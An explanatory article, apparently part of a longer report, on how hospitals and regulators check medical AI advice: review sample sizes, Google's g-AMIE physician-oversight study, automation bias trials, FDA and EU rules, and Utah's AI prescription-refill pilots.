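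Reviewers shouldn't know whether a doctor or a model wrote an answer, because their expectations could affect their ratings. At least two should grade each case separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If each reviewer notices 70% of serious errors, one reviewer misses 30%, and two both miss 9% if their misses are independent. The real benefit is probably smaller, since some errors are hard for anyone to spot.

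Extra reviewers can't make up for too few cases. Twenty specialists could find every error in the same 50 answers and still never see a mistake that the system makes once in 1,000 cases. The rule of three gives the number of cases needed. If a serious error occurs with probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

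So if reviewers find no serious errors in *n* cases, the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

| Cases reviewed | Upper bound if reviewers find no serious error | Chance of at least one error if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

A hospital would need 3,000 cases without a serious error to rule out a serious-error rate above 1 in 1,000. If two specialists each spent ten minutes on every case, the review would take 1,000 hours of their time. If they found one serious error, the hospital would need about 4,700 cases with no others. If the reviewers together noticed only 80% of serious errors, it would need 3,750 cases in which they found none, instead of 3,000.

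A hospital could save time by choosing cases likely to cause trouble, such as those of patients with drug allergies or vague symptoms. This is a good way to find the kinds of mistakes a system makes, but it can't show how often ordinary patients would be at risk. The results may also no longer apply after the developer replaces the base model or rewrites the pipeline's prompts.

### Google's guardrailed AMIE

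Google has tested having a doctor check an AI system's advice before the patient sees it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), a pipeline built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. g-AMIE interviews the patient by text chat but isn't allowed to give a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A physician later reviews the case and decides what to tell the patient.

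One agent takes the history, forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks questions to narrow it down. It then summarizes the conversation so that the patient can correct mistakes. A second agent checks every message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain individual medical advice. A third writes a clinical note with a diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees all of this beside the full transcript, can edit the note and the draft, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

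Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to avoid giving advice. The overseeing physicians, who had a median of 12 years' experience, didn't know who had conducted the interview. A separate group of physicians graded the results.

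| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first, according to a model judge | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseeing physician approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The comparison probably underestimates the human interviewers, as Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge. The interviewers had no special training for this unusual task, and physicians are used to giving advice while talking to a patient.

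The overseeing physicians' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and lowered it in 13. The independent graders found no significant improvement in its management plans either. They approved of the overseeing physician's decision in only half of the scenarios, and often thought that the physician hadn't edited the notes appropriately. The 93.3% approval rate is therefore weak evidence that the advice was right.

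The graders may have underrated some of these edits, because they and the overseeing physicians could disagree about the medicine or the purpose of the notes. The overseeing physicians also caught factual mistakes. In one note, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues found that the physicians consistently corrected invented or misremembered details, probably because they could check the notes against the transcript.

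Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full consultation by text had taken in an earlier study. However, the two studies weren't identical, and the physicians found it tiring to review and edit the notes.

Like AI Consult, g-AMIE can't supply the answer to a question nobody asked. Nobody can hear a heart murmur over text chat, so the overseeing physician would have to realize that someone needed to listen to the patient's heart. In interviews, the overseeing physicians said they wanted more ways to contact the patient directly.

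### When doctors accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration uses the term for both following bad advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt.

Researchers can measure the first kind of error by deliberately giving doctors bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. Showing clinicians a visual explanation of the recommendation didn't remove the effect.

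Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce clinicians' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller among very experienced readers, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

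Harm is less common when the software is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) includes a randomized crossover trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 12 of those the pathologist lost accuracy by adopting its wrong answer. This harm occurred in only 0.2% of all assessments, but in 10% of those in which the AI was wrong. A hospital needs both figures, because the first depends heavily on the software's accuracy and the second comes closer to measuring how well doctors resist its mistakes.

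In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds to agree with the AI about whether the share was above 25%, and 38 of those changes were wrong while 29 were right. Time pressure didn't make wrong changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. Too little data remained after exclusions for a firm statistical test.

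Doctors don't always copy what an AI system gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real care, in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier given the doctors' notes was barely better than chance at identifying whether the chatbot had assisted. This suggests that doctors weren't routinely copying its output, but the researchers didn't plant wrong advice, so the trial didn't measure how often doctors would have caught it.

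### Whether written reasoning helps a reviewer

A pipeline can show a reviewer its sources and the arguments for and against each diagnosis. These might help the reviewer find a mistake, or they might make a wrong answer more convincing.

The most direct evidence comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues' *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). They built CORA, a pipeline that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports until it rates the evidence as sufficient, then gives an answer with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

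Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. CORA's help led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. How they responded depended strongly on whether they thought a source supported CORA's answer:

| Situation | At least one source seemed supportive | No source seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right and the physician was wrong at first: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
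| CORA was wrong and the physician was right at first: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Checking the sources was sensible, because CORA answered 92.9% of questions correctly when most of the reviewing physicians saw a supportive source, and 65.8% when they didn't. But physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where a source seemed to support a wrong one.

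The difference is large enough to take seriously, but the study doesn't prove that the sources caused it. A physician already inclined to switch may have been quicker to see support for CORA's answer, and the researchers didn't randomly hide the sources from some physicians.

A written debate between simulated doctors could be more misleading than a list of sources. If three of MAI-DxO's roles agree on a diagnosis, a reviewer might treat their agreement as three independent opinions, even though the same model wrote all three. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

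Nobody appears to have tested whether reading MAI-DxO's debate notes helps doctors catch its mistakes. Researchers could give doctors a mix of right and wrong plans, randomly include the notes with some of them, and count how many wrong plans the doctors catch and how many right ones they reject. The notes would probably help most when they point to something a doctor can check, such as a missing blood culture or an allergy in the record.

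### The dispute over sign-off

Utah is testing whether an AI chatbot called Doctronic can refill prescriptions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports the objections of Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the state's medical board. Smith says patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. Doctronic's list of 190 drugs includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer.

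The best argument for requiring a doctor's approval is that a doctor may have or find information that the software lacks. Approval also makes a particular person responsible for the decision. If a software update introduces a dangerous mistake, doctors have a chance to notice it before it affects thousands of patients.

The argument against a universal requirement for expert review is that waiting for a doctor can also harm people. The Utah Office of AI Policy estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. Someone who runs out of an antidepressant may be safer with an automatic refill than with a two-week wait for an appointment.

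Review can also make a good system worse, just as a verifier's false alarms can cancel its benefit inside a pipeline. Suppose a doctor fixes half of a system's errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct answers:

| | System right 90% of the time | System right 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gained from fixing errors | 5.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Accuracy lost from spoiling correct answers | 2.7 points | 2.9 points |
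| Accuracy after review | 92.3% | 95.6% |

The edits to g-AMIE's diagnoses suggest that a doctor who would improve a weaker system's accuracy can slightly reduce a stronger system's. GPT-4 alone also outscored the doctors who used it in Goh's diagnostic trial.

But lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less safety. If the errors a doctor fixes could kill someone and the errors she introduces only lead to an extra blood test, patients are better off with the review. The evidence that systems outperform doctors also comes mostly from written cases and simulations, so it is a weak reason to drop review for new diagnoses and treatments. The case for dropping review is stronger when a patient is refilling a low-risk drug they have taken safely for years, if the software can recognize when something has changed.

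### What US and EU regulators require

US law exempts some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's current guidance, issued on January 29, 2026, explains the four conditions for this exemption:

- The software doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It uses medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing it.
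- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing information. The FDA doesn't consider this condition met if the decision is urgent, because a clinician probably wouldn't have time to check. The National Law Review notes that this could apply to many health care settings.

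A program could qualify for the exemption if it reads the symptoms and test results of the man with the murmur and gives his doctor a ranked list of diagnoses with reasons. The FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a single option, such as one antibiotic, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The program would be a medical device if it analyzed the images from the man's heart scan, told doctors how to treat him in an emergency, or gave its recommendations directly to him. In July 2026, an FDA spokesperson told reporters that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots.

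The FDA's guidance is nonbinding, and its main weakness is that clinicians who can check a recommendation may still miss a bad one. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test usability, but it doesn't set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that clinicians must detect. CORA's linked sources are the kind of information the FDA wants clinicians to have, yet physicians accepted wrong answers that those sources seemed to support.

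The European Union has no equivalent exemption. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an independent body before the developer can sell it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include medical devices of this kind. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. The article doesn't require a doctor to approve every recommendation.

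The Act originally set August 2027 as the date these requirements would apply to medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as August 2028. As of December 2026, developers must follow the device rules but not yet these additional requirements.

### Utah's pilots

Utah has gone further than most governments toward letting AI act without a doctor reviewing each decision. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state can relax its own rules for a company for up to 12 months and then extend the agreement. In Utah's prescription refill pilots, the software can't issue a new prescription, change a dose or refill a controlled substance.

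During the first phase, a doctor reviews every refill before it reaches a pharmacist. If Doctronic meets its safety targets and the state approves, the software can then send refills directly to pharmacists, who can still refer them to a doctor. Doctronic originally had to complete 250 prescriptions in total before advancing, but the state now requires 250 in each group of medications.

In March 2026, eleven members of the medical board asked the state to halt the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce pointed out in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. Physicians were still doing so in July, although the company expected to move to automatic refills soon. The company's initial agreement ran until October 2026, and any extension needed the state's approval.

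About three months after the launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. When the software and the supervising clinicians disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. The state did not yet have robust evidence that the program helped patients.

By the rule of three, even if doctors found no serious errors in 250 refills, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. Legion Health's separate pilot for psychiatric refills has a longer test. Doctors review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and their agreement with the software must exceed 98%. They review the next 1,000 afterward, with a target above 99%, and then check random samples each month.

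Legion could therefore pass the second stage with nine disagreements in 1,000 cases. If one of those is a dangerous mistake, the patient might already have the medicine by the time a doctor notices. Even if there were no serious errors in 1,000 cases, the true rate could still be as high as three in 1,000, which could harm many people if the service became popular.

Utah has since begun to allow AI to start treatment as well as continue it. In October, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review. One company, Nolla Health, can diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved medicines applied to the skin. This seems a sensible place to begin, since a mistake with mild acne is less likely to cause lasting harm than a missed heart infection.

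These agreements don't override federal law or remove a patient's right to sue. Doctronic's executives declined to say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Each prescription must carry the name of a licensed physician, who can approve it directly or through a set of rules for the software. Once a pilot reaches the second phase, that physician can be responsible for a prescription that no doctor has read.
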